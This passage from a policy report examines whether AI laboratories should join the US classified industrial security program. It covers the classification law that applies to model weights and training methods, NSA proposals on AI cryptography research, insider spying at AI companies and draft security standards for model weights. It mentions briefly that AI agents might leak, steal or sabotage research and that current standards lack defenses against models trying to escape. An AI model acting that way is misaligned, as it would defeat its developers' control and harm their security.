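| Three times as much | 3,134 | 4.0 years |
| Five times as much | 2,134 | 5.9 years |

DCSA's field staff completed an average of about 14 reviews each in 2025. At that rate, 500 additional reviews of average length would require about 35 more people, and 500 that each took five times as long would require nearly 180. Many of these people would have to be computer specialists, who would also have to authorise the same groups' new systems. DCSA is still developing the second phase of its training academy for these specialists, so it could not hire engineers and have them working in the field a month later.

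The remote center would be of little help with AI work, because it does not take sites with classified computers or foreign influence and generally excludes those that support critical technologies. Even an AI group that kept nothing classified on its premises might therefore stay with a regional office.

AI sites would probably get their reviews fairly promptly, because inspectors give priority to technologies that foreign governments want. Other contractors, such as a small firm making missile parts, would face most of the delays. To avoid delaying their reviews, an AI program would have to pay for additional inspectors and start training them well before its first laboratories opened.

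## Which parts of AI research can the rules legally cover?

The NISPOM rule protects only classified information, so it gives DCSA's inspectors no power over a company's trade secrets, even if they are worth far more than anything the government has shared. A private AI laboratory could therefore hold a facility clearance, pass every security review and still choose how to protect its most valuable model.

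The rule's definitions, in eCFR's *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions*, list two legal bases for classifying information: the president's order on classification and the Atomic Energy Act. A lesser category, controlled unclassified information, does not cover private research either, because it excludes anything that a company keeps in its own systems and neither received from the government nor created for it.

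### The test for classifying information

The test comes from section 1.1 of the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed. An official can classify information only if it meets four conditions:

1. The official has written authority to make the decision.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had it produced on its behalf, or controls it.
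3. The information belongs to one of eight categories. They include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
4. The official expects that disclosure could damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Advanced AI would often meet the third condition, because the science and technology category is so broad. The second condition is the main obstacle, and "control" does not get around it for the models the Pentagon licenses from OpenAI or Google. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and the Pentagon did not originate those models. It cannot gain control of them by classifying them as Secret, because it must have control before it can classify them.

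The order also forbids officials to classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security", or to classify anything in order to restrain competition. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified, but this last provision does not give anyone a right to go to court. People who are authorised to see the information can challenge its classification within the agency and then appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. The Canadian founder in the earlier example could not use this procedure to challenge the classification of her own method.

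Five kinds of material show how the test works for AI.

| Material | Can the government classify it? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained with private money | No, unless it first acquires an interest in them | Fairly clear |
| Weights trained under a government contract | Yes, if disclosure would damage national security | Clear, except where private and public money mix |
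| Private model further trained on classified data | The new version, usually; the original, no | Disputed for weights that reveal little of the data |
| Training method | Sometimes, if researchers developed it for the government | Heavily disputed for general methods |
| Results of a weapons-related safety test | Yes, if the government ran or commissioned the test | Disputed for private tests |

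### Model weights

Suppose a company trains a model with its investors' money and then sells the Pentagon access to it. The government doesn't own the weights, and the company didn't produce them for the government, so they don't meet the second condition. If the company installs a copy on a classified network, staff have to protect that copy along with the classified information on the network, but the identical file on the company's commercial servers remains unclassified.

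Section 117.13 of the NISPOM rule applies the same limit to work that contractors develop outside their classified contracts. The government can classify this work only if it incorporates classified information that the contractor had already seen, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in the work. A contractor that thinks its work ought to be classified should protect it as if it were and submit it to the agency concerned for a decision. The contractor can label the work as proprietary while it waits.

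The government could acquire an interest by buying the model or paying for exclusive rights. Taking the model without the owner's consent would require a law allowing it, and the Constitution would require fair compensation, which could reach billions of dollars for a leading model.

Weights trained under a government contract are a much simpler case. The company made them for the government, so they can meet the second condition even if the company keeps the intellectual property. An official still has to choose a category and describe the harm, and the contractor needs instructions on what to protect, which normally come in the DD 254 or a classification guide.

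Mixed funding makes this harder. If a company spends $900 million of its own on a general model and the government then pays $20 million to adapt it for satellite images, the government could classify the adapted version but would have only a weak claim to the original, which existed before the contract. If the government wants to control a model from the start, it should therefore fund the initial training as well as the adaptation.

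Further training on classified data raises a different problem, which is whether the resulting weights are classified. The order treats new material as classified if it incorporates, paraphrases, restates or generates classified information "in new form". A model that can recite a secret report clearly contains it. But if training on secret sonar recordings has made a model slightly better at recognising submarines, the model may reveal almost nothing about any recording. The definition does not settle whether its weights are secret. An agency can settle this by issuing a guide that classifies all weights trained on Secret data as Secret. Without one, a cautious contractor would probably treat them that way anyway.

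Developers can sometimes keep the classified part of a model separate. One common technique leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the results of extra training in a small additional file, called an adapter. The order requires officials to put a small classified portion of a document in a separate addendum where practicable, and its definition of a document covers any recorded information. An adapter could similarly hold the classified part of a model, leaving the company free to use the original model commercially.

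Classification also lasts much longer than most models stay useful. An official who cannot set an earlier declassification date must normally set it at 10 years, but can choose up to 25 years if the information is sensitive enough. Few companies would still want to run a ten-year-old model, though a training method might stay valuable for that long.

### Training methods

A method that cut the computing power needed to train a model by 90 percent could be more valuable than any one set of weights, because its owner could reuse it for every later model. Like privately funded weights, the method would fall outside the order if a company's researchers invented it with private money, but it would meet the ownership condition if they invented it under a government contract. It is less clear whether a method invented under a grant would meet that condition, because under federal law a contract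 buys something for the government, while a grant supports the recipient's own work for a public purpose.

The dispute would then be about the order's ban on classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. The order doesn't define "basic" or "clearly". Officials could argue that a cheaper way to train every model is clearly related, because it also makes it cheaper to train models that break into computers or design weapons. Researchers could reply that the same method would improve translation software, and that almost any advance in mathematics or computing would count as clearly related under such a loose test.

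The researchers seem to have the better reading for general-purpose methods, because the ban would protect very little if it stopped applying whenever research had a possible military use. Their argument is much weaker for a method designed to make a model better at finding flaws in military software. In practice, the official's view would usually prevail because courts tend to defer to the executive on what would harm national security.

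Even if the government has validly classified a method, a rival that never had access to the government's version could discover it with its own money and publish it. A company that does both classified and commercial work has less freedom, because Section 117.13 requires it to mark its own work as classified if the government has already identified the same information as classified. If its commercial researchers reinvented a method that their cleared colleagues know, the company would struggle to prove that nobody had passed on a hint. Some laboratories may respond by keeping their best researchers out of the government program.

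### Weapons-related safety tests

AI developers test whether their models could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or attack computer systems. When the government runs the test, it owns the results and can classify them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude for nuclear risks in 2024.

President Trump expanded the role of secret testing in June 2026. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) requires officials to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share the assessments with developers, but a developer would need staff with security clearances to read any that remained classified.

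It is less clear whether the rules cover private tests. Suppose a company hires biologists to test whether its model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. The results would fall within the category for weapons of mass destruction, but the company would have produced them for itself rather than for the government. Executive Order 13526 requires a government contractor to protect information that it believes needs classification and to send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide, but the ownership condition still applies. If the company had no government contract covering the test, the agency would probably have to persuade it to keep the results private.

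An agency can avoid the uncertainty by commissioning the test before anyone runs it. The company might then be unable to publish the results, or even show them to most of the engineers who could fix the model.

### Nuclear data and patent applications

Nuclear information is the main exception to the rule that the government can classify only its own information. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data on nuclear weapons, on producing the material used in them, or on using that material for energy is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. Executive Order 13526 leaves its classification entirely to the act.

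The Energy Department holds that the act also covers private work. In 2001 it classified parts of a privately developed laser process for enriching uranium. On that view, if an AI model produced a workable design for part of a bomb, the design would immediately be Restricted Data, even if the developer had never worked for the government. It is an open question whether the model's weights would also be Restricted Data because they could produce the design.

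The courts have never settled how far the Atomic Energy Act can restrict people who use no government secrets. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, even though the writer had relied on unclassified material. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the act was consistent with free speech. The act makes nuclear data secret from the moment it is created, but it doesn't cover AI. Congress would have to pass a new law to treat training methods the same way.

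The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any private invention, but only once someone applies for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but the government can renew it repeatedly. Inventors can claim compensation, and anyone who deliberately breaks an order can go to prison for up to two years.

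An AI laboratory can easily avoid this law by keeping a training method as a trade secret, because it then files no patent application for the government to act on. The law fits model weights even less well, because a patent protects an invention, not a file of learned numbers. The economic effects of secrecy orders, discussed later, might also discourage companies from filing.

The NSA has tried this with cryptography. In 1978 the patent office, at the NSA's request, issued a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The government withdrew the order within months after protests from the university and others.

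### The 1985 policy on fundamental research

President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985, after officials had become worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American science. The directive covers research that the government funds at universities and laboratories. It says that the results of fundamental research should stay open as far as possible, and that the government should use classification where national security requires control. Agencies may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified research, except as other laws provide.

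"Fundamental research" means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development. A university team's federally funded study of why neural networks learn would normally qualify, but a company's secret work on its next commercial model would not, even if the scientific questions were the same.

Under the directive, agencies should decide whether to classify a university AI project before they award the money. They cannot let a team work openly and then impose informal secrecy because the results look useful to China. They could still classify results that met the test in Executive Order 13526, but students and foreign colleagues might already know them.

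The directive does not bind Congress, and a later president can replace it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it in 2001. It also protects only federally funded research, so it offers little help to a private laboratory that receives an unwelcome request from an intelligence agency.

### The NSA's proposals on cryptography

Three companies have reportedly received such a request. Reuters reported on 6 December 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered research into cryptography because the NSA asked them to. According to two unnamed sources in the story, which appears in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the agency was also considering three lasting restrictions:

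- People in the AI industry would need a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get the first look at any significant code-breaking discovery.

Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November, the sources said. Neither company responded to Reuters. The day before, Anthropic (2026) had published a joint statement with OpenAI that did not mention a pause. The two companies said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

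The weaknesses do not affect the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist future quantum computers. On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to move to those standards faster. According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Axios reported four days later that the laboratories had told the agency they could plausibly break encryption.

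Nobody has publicly identified a law that would let the NSA impose the proposed restrictions. Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls them a directive, whereas Reuters describes requests and proposals. The Democracy Now! piece also describes the legal authority as unclear.

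Executive Order 13526 would provide only part of the authority. Cryptology is one of its categories, and a method for breaking widely used encryption would threaten national security. But if the companies found the weaknesses with their own models and money, the findings would not meet the ownership condition. The June order on AI does not supply the missing authority, because its framework for giving the government early access to models is voluntary and it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

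Before requiring clearances, the NSA would also have to classify the research or bring the researchers into work that used its own secrets, because clearances are only for classified work. It could lawfully do either by hiring the companies to search for weaknesses, because they would then be producing the results for the government. Export controls, covered later, might separately limit which foreign employees could work on the models.

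The companies may agree to the rules voluntarily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research happens and "who sees what when". The government would not need new legal powers over companies that signed an agreement, but the agreement would not bind university researchers, foreign laboratories or a start-up that refused.

Critics doubt that restrictions would work even if they were legal. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, arguing that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Another source said that cryptographers from other countries might lose access to their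 own work if the government classified it. That fear is realistic because only U.S. citizens can get ordinary clearances.

The 90-day figure weakens the case for a long pause but not necessarily for a short one. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Keeping an attack secret for even three months could give many organisations time to replace their most important systems. The secrecy would help far less if the companies also stopped looking for weaknesses in the replacements, and in their joint statement they defend such testing as the way people come to trust cryptographic systems.

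Critics are also concerned about the government's past involvement in encryption. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls the Clipper Chip, a 1993 proposal for encryption hardware with spare keys held by government agencies. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned the proposal. Castro also cites the NSA's influence over a standard for generating cryptographic keys, which the standards agency withdrew after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

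The Clipper Chip case shows the value of letting outsiders test a system, although it involved a government design and not a ban on research. The second case is more relevant to the NSA's request for a first look. The agency protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, so it might want to keep a newly discovered weakness for its own use. If the companies agree to show it their discoveries first, they could ask for a fixed deadline after which they may warn whoever maintains the affected software.

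## Would clearing AI research groups stop the theft of models and methods?

Putting AI research into the NISP would make it much harder for a hacker to steal a model over the internet, if the model stays on an isolated classified computer. The program protects less well against a trusted employee who decides to steal, and it does almost nothing for unclassified research on a company's ordinary network. Sharing the same secrets among many groups could cancel out the benefit, even if every group became more secure.

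### Stealing a file and stealing an idea

A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. Their size also makes them harder to copy unnoticed, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS based partly on interviews with security experts. But a thief who gets the weights can run the model immediately.

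Methods are much easier to carry away than models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the nonprofit research organisation RAND, examines how to protect them. Its example of a small but valuable idea is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An overheard phone call could have given that idea away. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival that stole two years of improvements could reach the same performance with one-eighth of the computing power. The rival would still need chips, data and skilled engineers to use them.

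The RAND team listed 44 ways to steal methods and drew on the views of 20 experts. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who talk too much. They also thought an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could use some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

| Threat | The program's main controls | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | Classified computers with no internet connection | The company's ordinary network, and infected files that staff carry in |
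| Recruited or planted insiders | Citizenship rule, background investigation, continuous vetting, insider threat program | People who turn after vetting, and staff without clearances |
| Supply-chain compromise | FOCI checks and system authorisation | Chips, free software and training data from outside |
| Ideas in people's heads | Need-to-know and a lifelong secrecy agreement | Former employees' memories, and anything unclassified |

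### Remote intrusion

The program's most valuable protection for weights is isolation from the internet, which prevents a hacker on another continent from logging in to the cluster. But malicious software can still get in, as it did in 2008, when an infected flash drive spread it onto the US military's classified networks. An AI group that regularly carries in code and datasets would give attackers many chances to do the same, though they would still need a way to get terabytes of data out.

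A company's ordinary network is a much easier target. In early 2018, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes from a US Navy contractor, including plans for a new submarine missile. The contractor had kept the sensitive material on an unclassified network.

An AI laboratory could have the same problem on a larger scale. Five people familiar with OpenAI's security told Reuters that employees had been warning its leaders about security lapses since before ChatGPT launched in 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). OpenAI kept most of its code in one huge repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub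 and Slack, two commercial services.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository does not contain its model weights. One of the sources said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security.

A facility clearance would not have forced OpenAI to fix the repository, because DCSA's inspectors have no authority over unclassified research. If the government had validly classified a training method stored there, OpenAI would have had to move it to an authorised computer and limit access to cleared people who needed it. The protection would come from moving the research, which a company could also do without a clearance.

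### Recruited and planted insiders

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, nine days later. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the charge as intercepting or attempting to intercept conversations. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research and dealings with the government, and the engineer was not authorized to enter it.

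According to Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, cameras had recorded the accused employee near the room almost a dozen times in September, but the room itself had no camera. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A court filing cited by AsiaOne alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. Bhutia (2026), in *Espionage Comes For AI*, points out that these links do not prove he was working for a government.

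If the meetings had been classified, the program's rules would have made such an attempt harder. A Saudi national who was not also a US citizen could not have held an ordinary clearance, and a SCIF has strict controls on electronic devices and entry. But the engineer could have held an uncleared job elsewhere in the company, and executives would probably still have discussed product plans and hiring in ordinary conference rooms, where he could have left a recorder.

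The citizenship rule is also a blunt way to screen out spies, because it would exclude thousands of honest foreign researchers. It would have kept Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked for Google, out of classified research. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of stealing Google's AI secrets, which he had copied into a notes app, converted to PDFs and uploaded to a personal account. An isolated network would have blocked the upload without excluding anyone by nationality.

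Background investigations are better suited to catching impostors. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before Anthropic went public in November, it warned investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and would probably keep trying. Government investigators can compare an applicant's fingerprints and history with records that private employers cannot see. They would have more trouble catching someone with a real identity and a clean past whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited.

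Recruitment after hiring is even harder to detect. Continuous vetting can pick up an arrest or a large debt, but not a new friend who asks too many questions. Cleared employees must report suspicious contacts, but this helps only if they recognise the danger and tell the truth.

This problem also affects executives. A company's own security staff may find it hard to confront their boss about a relationship with someone suspected of passing information to a foreign government. Under the NISP, the facility security officer has to report the concern to the government, which can take away the executive's access.

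AI companies are already tightening their own security without waiting for the government. According to the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025. OpenAI's hires rose from 9 to 22, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Constantin reports that OpenAI has divided its offices into zones with different access rules, and that Meta has put its most advanced AI team in a building that other employees cannot enter.

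Because of these changes, a clearance would add less at the largest companies. A university team or a 30-person start-up cannot hire a dozen former intelligence officers, so the government's investigators and threat briefings would probably help it more than they would help a large company.

Personnel clearances were not designed to address the risks of AI agents. The RAND team warns that a research assistant program with access to a whole codebase might reveal restricted work to an unauthorized person. An agent might also steal or sabotage research. Background investigations don't apply to software, so a cleared group would have to limit an agent's access through the group's computer controls.

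### Ideas that leave with the employee

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of training methods with them, even if they return their laptops. California, home to most of the leading laboratories, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Confidentiality agreements still apply, but an employer may struggle to prove that a former employee passed on an idea in conversation.

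Classification would give the employee stronger reasons to keep quiet. The secrecy agreement that comes with a clearance lasts for life, and revealing classified information can lead to prison. The FBI also has more reason to investigate a leak of military secrets than a dispute between two software companies. These threats work better on people who plan to stay in the United States than on someone who already intends to move abroad and work for a foreign government.

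Need-to-know is the more useful control, because a researcher who has seen only one part of a training process can give away only that part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this separation as the central principle for protecting methods. At their highest security level, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff face travel bans and may even have to live on site. The NISPOM rule requires much less for ordinary Secret work.

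Even with strict separation, someone has to understand how the data, the model's design and the training method fit together, and that person becomes a very attractive target.

Shielding rooms against stray signals may also protect methods more than weights. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites an attack that reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model from the power its hardware used. A design is far smaller than a weights file, so a weak signal might reveal it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, data center standards outside classified work rarely include enough protection against such signals. SCIFs do include it. Among the experts consulted for the RAND study, most from intelligence agencies thought this protection essential, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted it was worth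 paying for.

### Attacks through suppliers

AI developers build on free software that strangers maintain, so an attacker can slip malicious code into a package and wait for a laboratory to install it. Experts in the RAND study rated such attacks feasible for every class of attacker. They thought tampering with hardware was much harder for amateurs, because it requires physical access or a relationship with the manufacturer.

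The NISP vets contractors for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), but that vetting does not extend to every company whose chips or code are in a contractor's cluster. Clearing a developer would also not give it an alternative to Chinese parts. Arnold, drawing on a 2025 study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, warns that these parts could give spies a way into American data centers, and that developers often have no other supplier.

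An isolated network would at least stop malicious software from sending the data it collects out over the internet, but it would not prevent sabotage through poisoned training data. The National Industrial Security Program's default security settings require only limited protection against tampering.

### Security standards written for AI

The usual scale for AI security comes from a 2024 report by RAND, which argued that stolen weights would give an attacker the most valuable thing an AI company has. It identified 38 ways to steal them and set out five security levels, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains. Each level matches a stronger attacker:

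- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the leading cyber powers.
- Level 5 could plausibly stop most of those powers' highest-priority operations, which might involve 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of $1 billion.

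The NISP bases its requirements on how much harm disclosure could do, so a Secret document gets much the same basic protection regardless of how many spies want it.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the current standard for the highest level, is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, along with a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. It borrows a good deal from classified work, including isolated networks, SCIF construction rules and a private version of the SF 86 questionnaire.

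| | NISP | Draft Level 5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Information the government has classified | Models and research that the company selects |
| Who approves the staff | The government | The company |
| Who approves the rooms | DCSA, an intelligence authority or sometimes the contractor | The company's security chief or site security manager |
| Who can enforce it | The government, by withdrawing a clearance | No outside body, because companies adopt it voluntarily |
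| Limits on copying weights | General rules for moving classified files | A physical limit on the speed of outgoing data |
| AI chips | No specific requirements | Built-in security features, with tests on a sample of chips |

The draft's strictest rules apply to "weight enclaves", the small part of the isolated network where computers can read the most sensitive models directly. Researchers cannot run a program inside an enclave until someone has tested and digitally signed it, and two authorised people have to approve critical operations on the weights. Most research takes place elsewhere on the isolated network.

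The limit on outgoing data works even if the other defenses fail. For example, if a model took up one terabyte and the connection could send only one megabit per second, a thief would need about 93 days of uninterrupted copying to get it out. The limit would not stop the theft of a method short enough to fit in an email. It can also hinder legitimate work, because companies that train one model across several data centers need to move large amounts of data between them. The draft would require them to carry large transfers on encrypted drives, and it concedes that this might make such training infeasible.

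A cleared AI group would have some but not all of the features of Level 5. The task force plans to build its complete standard on the requirements for Impact Level 6, the military grade for Secret cloud systems, so it treats the security of a Secret network as a starting point for defending an advanced model against the strongest states.

But the draft also shows why private companies may need the government's help. It calls private vetting "inherently limited" and leaves open whether companies can reach Level 5 without that help. It mentions classified contracts as one option, which would bring the companies into the NISP. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly reserve cleared staff for their highest level, as a more direct but "still imperfect" defense against planted spies.

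No company can buy Level 5 security today. The task force wants laboratories to have that option by 2028 or 2029, and it is building mock data centers with some of them, according to MATS, a research training program. The draft does not yet include specific defenses against AI models that try to escape or sabotage research. The best available methods for detecting poisoned data would not stop a sophisticated attacker, according to the draft.

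Government standards are also at an early stage. Speakers at a July workshop organised by the federal standards agency, NIST (2026), presented the Level 5 work, a RAND standard for Level 3 and a federal framework for AI data centers. NIST then published its own draft recommendations, which the law firm Wiley summarised in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The NISP has a major advantage over all of these because it already has legal force and inspectors.

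### What the program's record can show

Clearances have not stopped some very large thefts. Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee with a Top Secret clearance, copied a huge number of files from the NSA in 2013 and gave many of them to journalists. Harold Martin, who worked for a series of contractors, took classified material home for about 20 years before the FBI arrested him in 2016. Investigators seized up to 50 terabytes of data from him, more than 300 times the size of a model with 70 billion weights.

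Both men were American citizens who had passed background investigations. They took the material mainly from government agencies, so their cases are better evidence about vetting and internal controls than about DCSA's inspections of company sites. Martin does not appear to have given his collection to anyone, but a foreign spy with the same access could have passed it on.

Contractors have had to run insider threat programs since 2016, and continuous vetting has replaced the long gaps between investigations, so Snowden might find it harder to take so much today. Two famous cases don't show that clearances are useless, since millions of people have held them without stealing anything. That record is only weak evidence that clearances prevent theft, however, because most of those people would not have stolen anything without a clearance either.

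No public figure shows how many thefts the program has prevented. DCSA's violation figures can't be used to estimate this, because contractors report most violations themselves. A fair test would compare theft at similar cleared and uncleared laboratories that were equally good at detecting it. Nobody has published such a comparison, and it would still miss thefts that went undetected.

The best argument for the program is that its controls work together. A foreign service that wants a model from an uncleared laboratory can try a stolen password, a fake applicant, a bribed engineer or a careless conversation on Slack. If the model is on an isolated classified system, the password is useless from outside, the applicant has to pass a government investigation, and the engineer has to get the file past colleagues and access controls. Each control is imperfect, but a spy may have to get past several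 of them undetected.

The government can also see patterns that no single company can. If the same supposed recruiter approaches staff at six laboratories, each laboratory may dismiss the approach as an odd message. DCSA receives suspicious contact reports from across the industry, so it could connect the approaches and warn the other laboratories.

Commercial pressure may also weaken security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. If that is true, a company that slows down to protect its methods may lose to one that does not. A shared legal requirement would remove some of that disadvantage, at least among the groups in the program. Arnold similarly argues for treating the riskiest models like nuclear facilities, with federal vetting, clearances and government-audited data centers, while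 leaving low-risk models alone.

Much of the protection depends on the program working as designed, and inspectors who come every two or three years cannot ensure that a laboratory checks its computer logs every day. On the available evidence, clearing AI research groups would probably bring a real reduction in the risk of theft for model weights on a classified cluster, a smaller one for classified methods, and little change for unclassified work.

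### The risk of having many sites

Even a large reduction in risk at each site may not be enough if many sites hold the same weights. Suppose each of 20 sites has a 2 percent chance a year of having the weights stolen, and a theft at one site does not affect the chances at the others. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates.

Suppose 20 sites hold a copy of the model, and each has a 2 percent chance of having it stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 20 get through the year safely is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67 percent. That leaves about a 33 percent chance that a thief gets the model from at least one site.

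If joining the NISP halved the risk at each of the 20 sites to 1 percent, the chance of at least one loss would fall from 33 percent to 18 percent. That is still nine times the 2 percent risk of keeping the weights at a single site without the program. To bring the total risk for 20 sites down to 2 percent, the program would have to cut the risk at each one by 95 percent, to about 0.1 percent.

The result changes if each site holds only part of the model. Suppose ten sites hold one half of the weights, ten more hold the other half, and a thief needs both.

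| Who holds the weights | Yearly chance of losing the whole model at 2 percent risk per site | At 1 percent risk per site |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 sites have a full copy | 33% | 18% |
| Ten sites have one half, ten have the other | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| One site has the only copy | 2% | 1% |

Splitting the weights therefore reduces the danger much more than halving the risk at every site would. Splitting them is awkward in practice because a computer normally needs all the weights to run a model. A rival could also learn something about the model's design from half of them.

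Methods are easier to divide. If each of the 20 sites developed a different method and knew only that one, the chance of losing at least one method in a year would still be 33 percent. But each theft would reveal only one-twentieth of the methods, and the average yearly loss would be 2 percent of the total. If every site knew every method, a single theft could reveal them all.

Real risks are not independent or equal. A flaw in software that all the sites use could expose them together, and a spy who fails at a well-defended laboratory can try a weaker one. If 19 sites each have a 1 percent risk and one careless site has a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one loss is 26 percent, even treating the risks as independent. Removing the weights from the careless site would cut that to 17 percent. A program with a common minimum standard could do a lot of good by finding that site before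 a spy does.

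## What would it cost in hiring and speed?

The biggest drawback would probably be the people a classified program could not hire. A clearance normally requires US citizenship, and a reasonable guess is that between a quarter and a half of the leading AI researchers in the United States are not citizens. Clearance delays for those who are citizens would matter less, because they can do unclassified work while they wait. Secrecy may also slow the research itself, though nobody seems to have measured that effect in AI.

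### How many researchers would be ineligible

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. This is the figure people quote most often, but it includes US citizens, who can apply for a clearance. A researcher who was born in Beijing and became an American in 2015 counts toward the 70 percent, as does a Texan with a degree from Oxford.

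Newer figures have similar problems. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) cites an estimate that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers have undergraduate degrees from other countries, but the estimate does not seem limited to people working in the United States. The paper also reports that roughly 70 percent of Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers were born abroad, but that figure again includes many citizens.

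The same article also reports that non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields. This figure is more useful because it measures citizenship, though only at graduation. Many of these graduates later get green cards and can usually apply for citizenship five years after that. Chinese and Indian researchers, who make up about a third of the elite group, may wait years for a green card because of per-country limits. A program that recruited mainly new PhDs would therefore lose more of its candidates than one that recruited people in mid-career.

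AI companies do not publish their staff's citizenship, so any overall estimate needs assumptions. Suppose 70 of every 100 leading researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated, and five of those 70 have been US citizens since birth. If 60 percent of the other 65 have become citizens, 26 of the 100 are ineligible for a clearance. If only 30 percent have, about 46 are ineligible. Among 10,000 researchers, that would be roughly 2,600 to 4,600 people. By comparison, DCSA would refuse 200 at its usual rate if all 10,000 could apply.

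The exclusions would affect founders as well as staff. Kraus cites research finding that 60 percent of the US companies on *Forbes*'s list of promising AI start-ups had at least one immigrant co-founder. Six of the eight inventors of the transformer were born outside the United States. Some of these people are citizens now, but a program that started before they became citizens might have excluded them.

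### The June 2026 access order

In June 2026 the government briefly imposed a nationality limit on a leading AI company, using export controls instead of classification. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The government can therefore try to restrict a private model that it has no power to classify.

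Just Security, citing The Information, says officials had already discussed a broader restriction that would have barred foreign employees of US laboratories from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept it out of the president's executive order of 2 June. A presidential memorandum from about the same time instead offered AI companies the government's help with vetting their staff.

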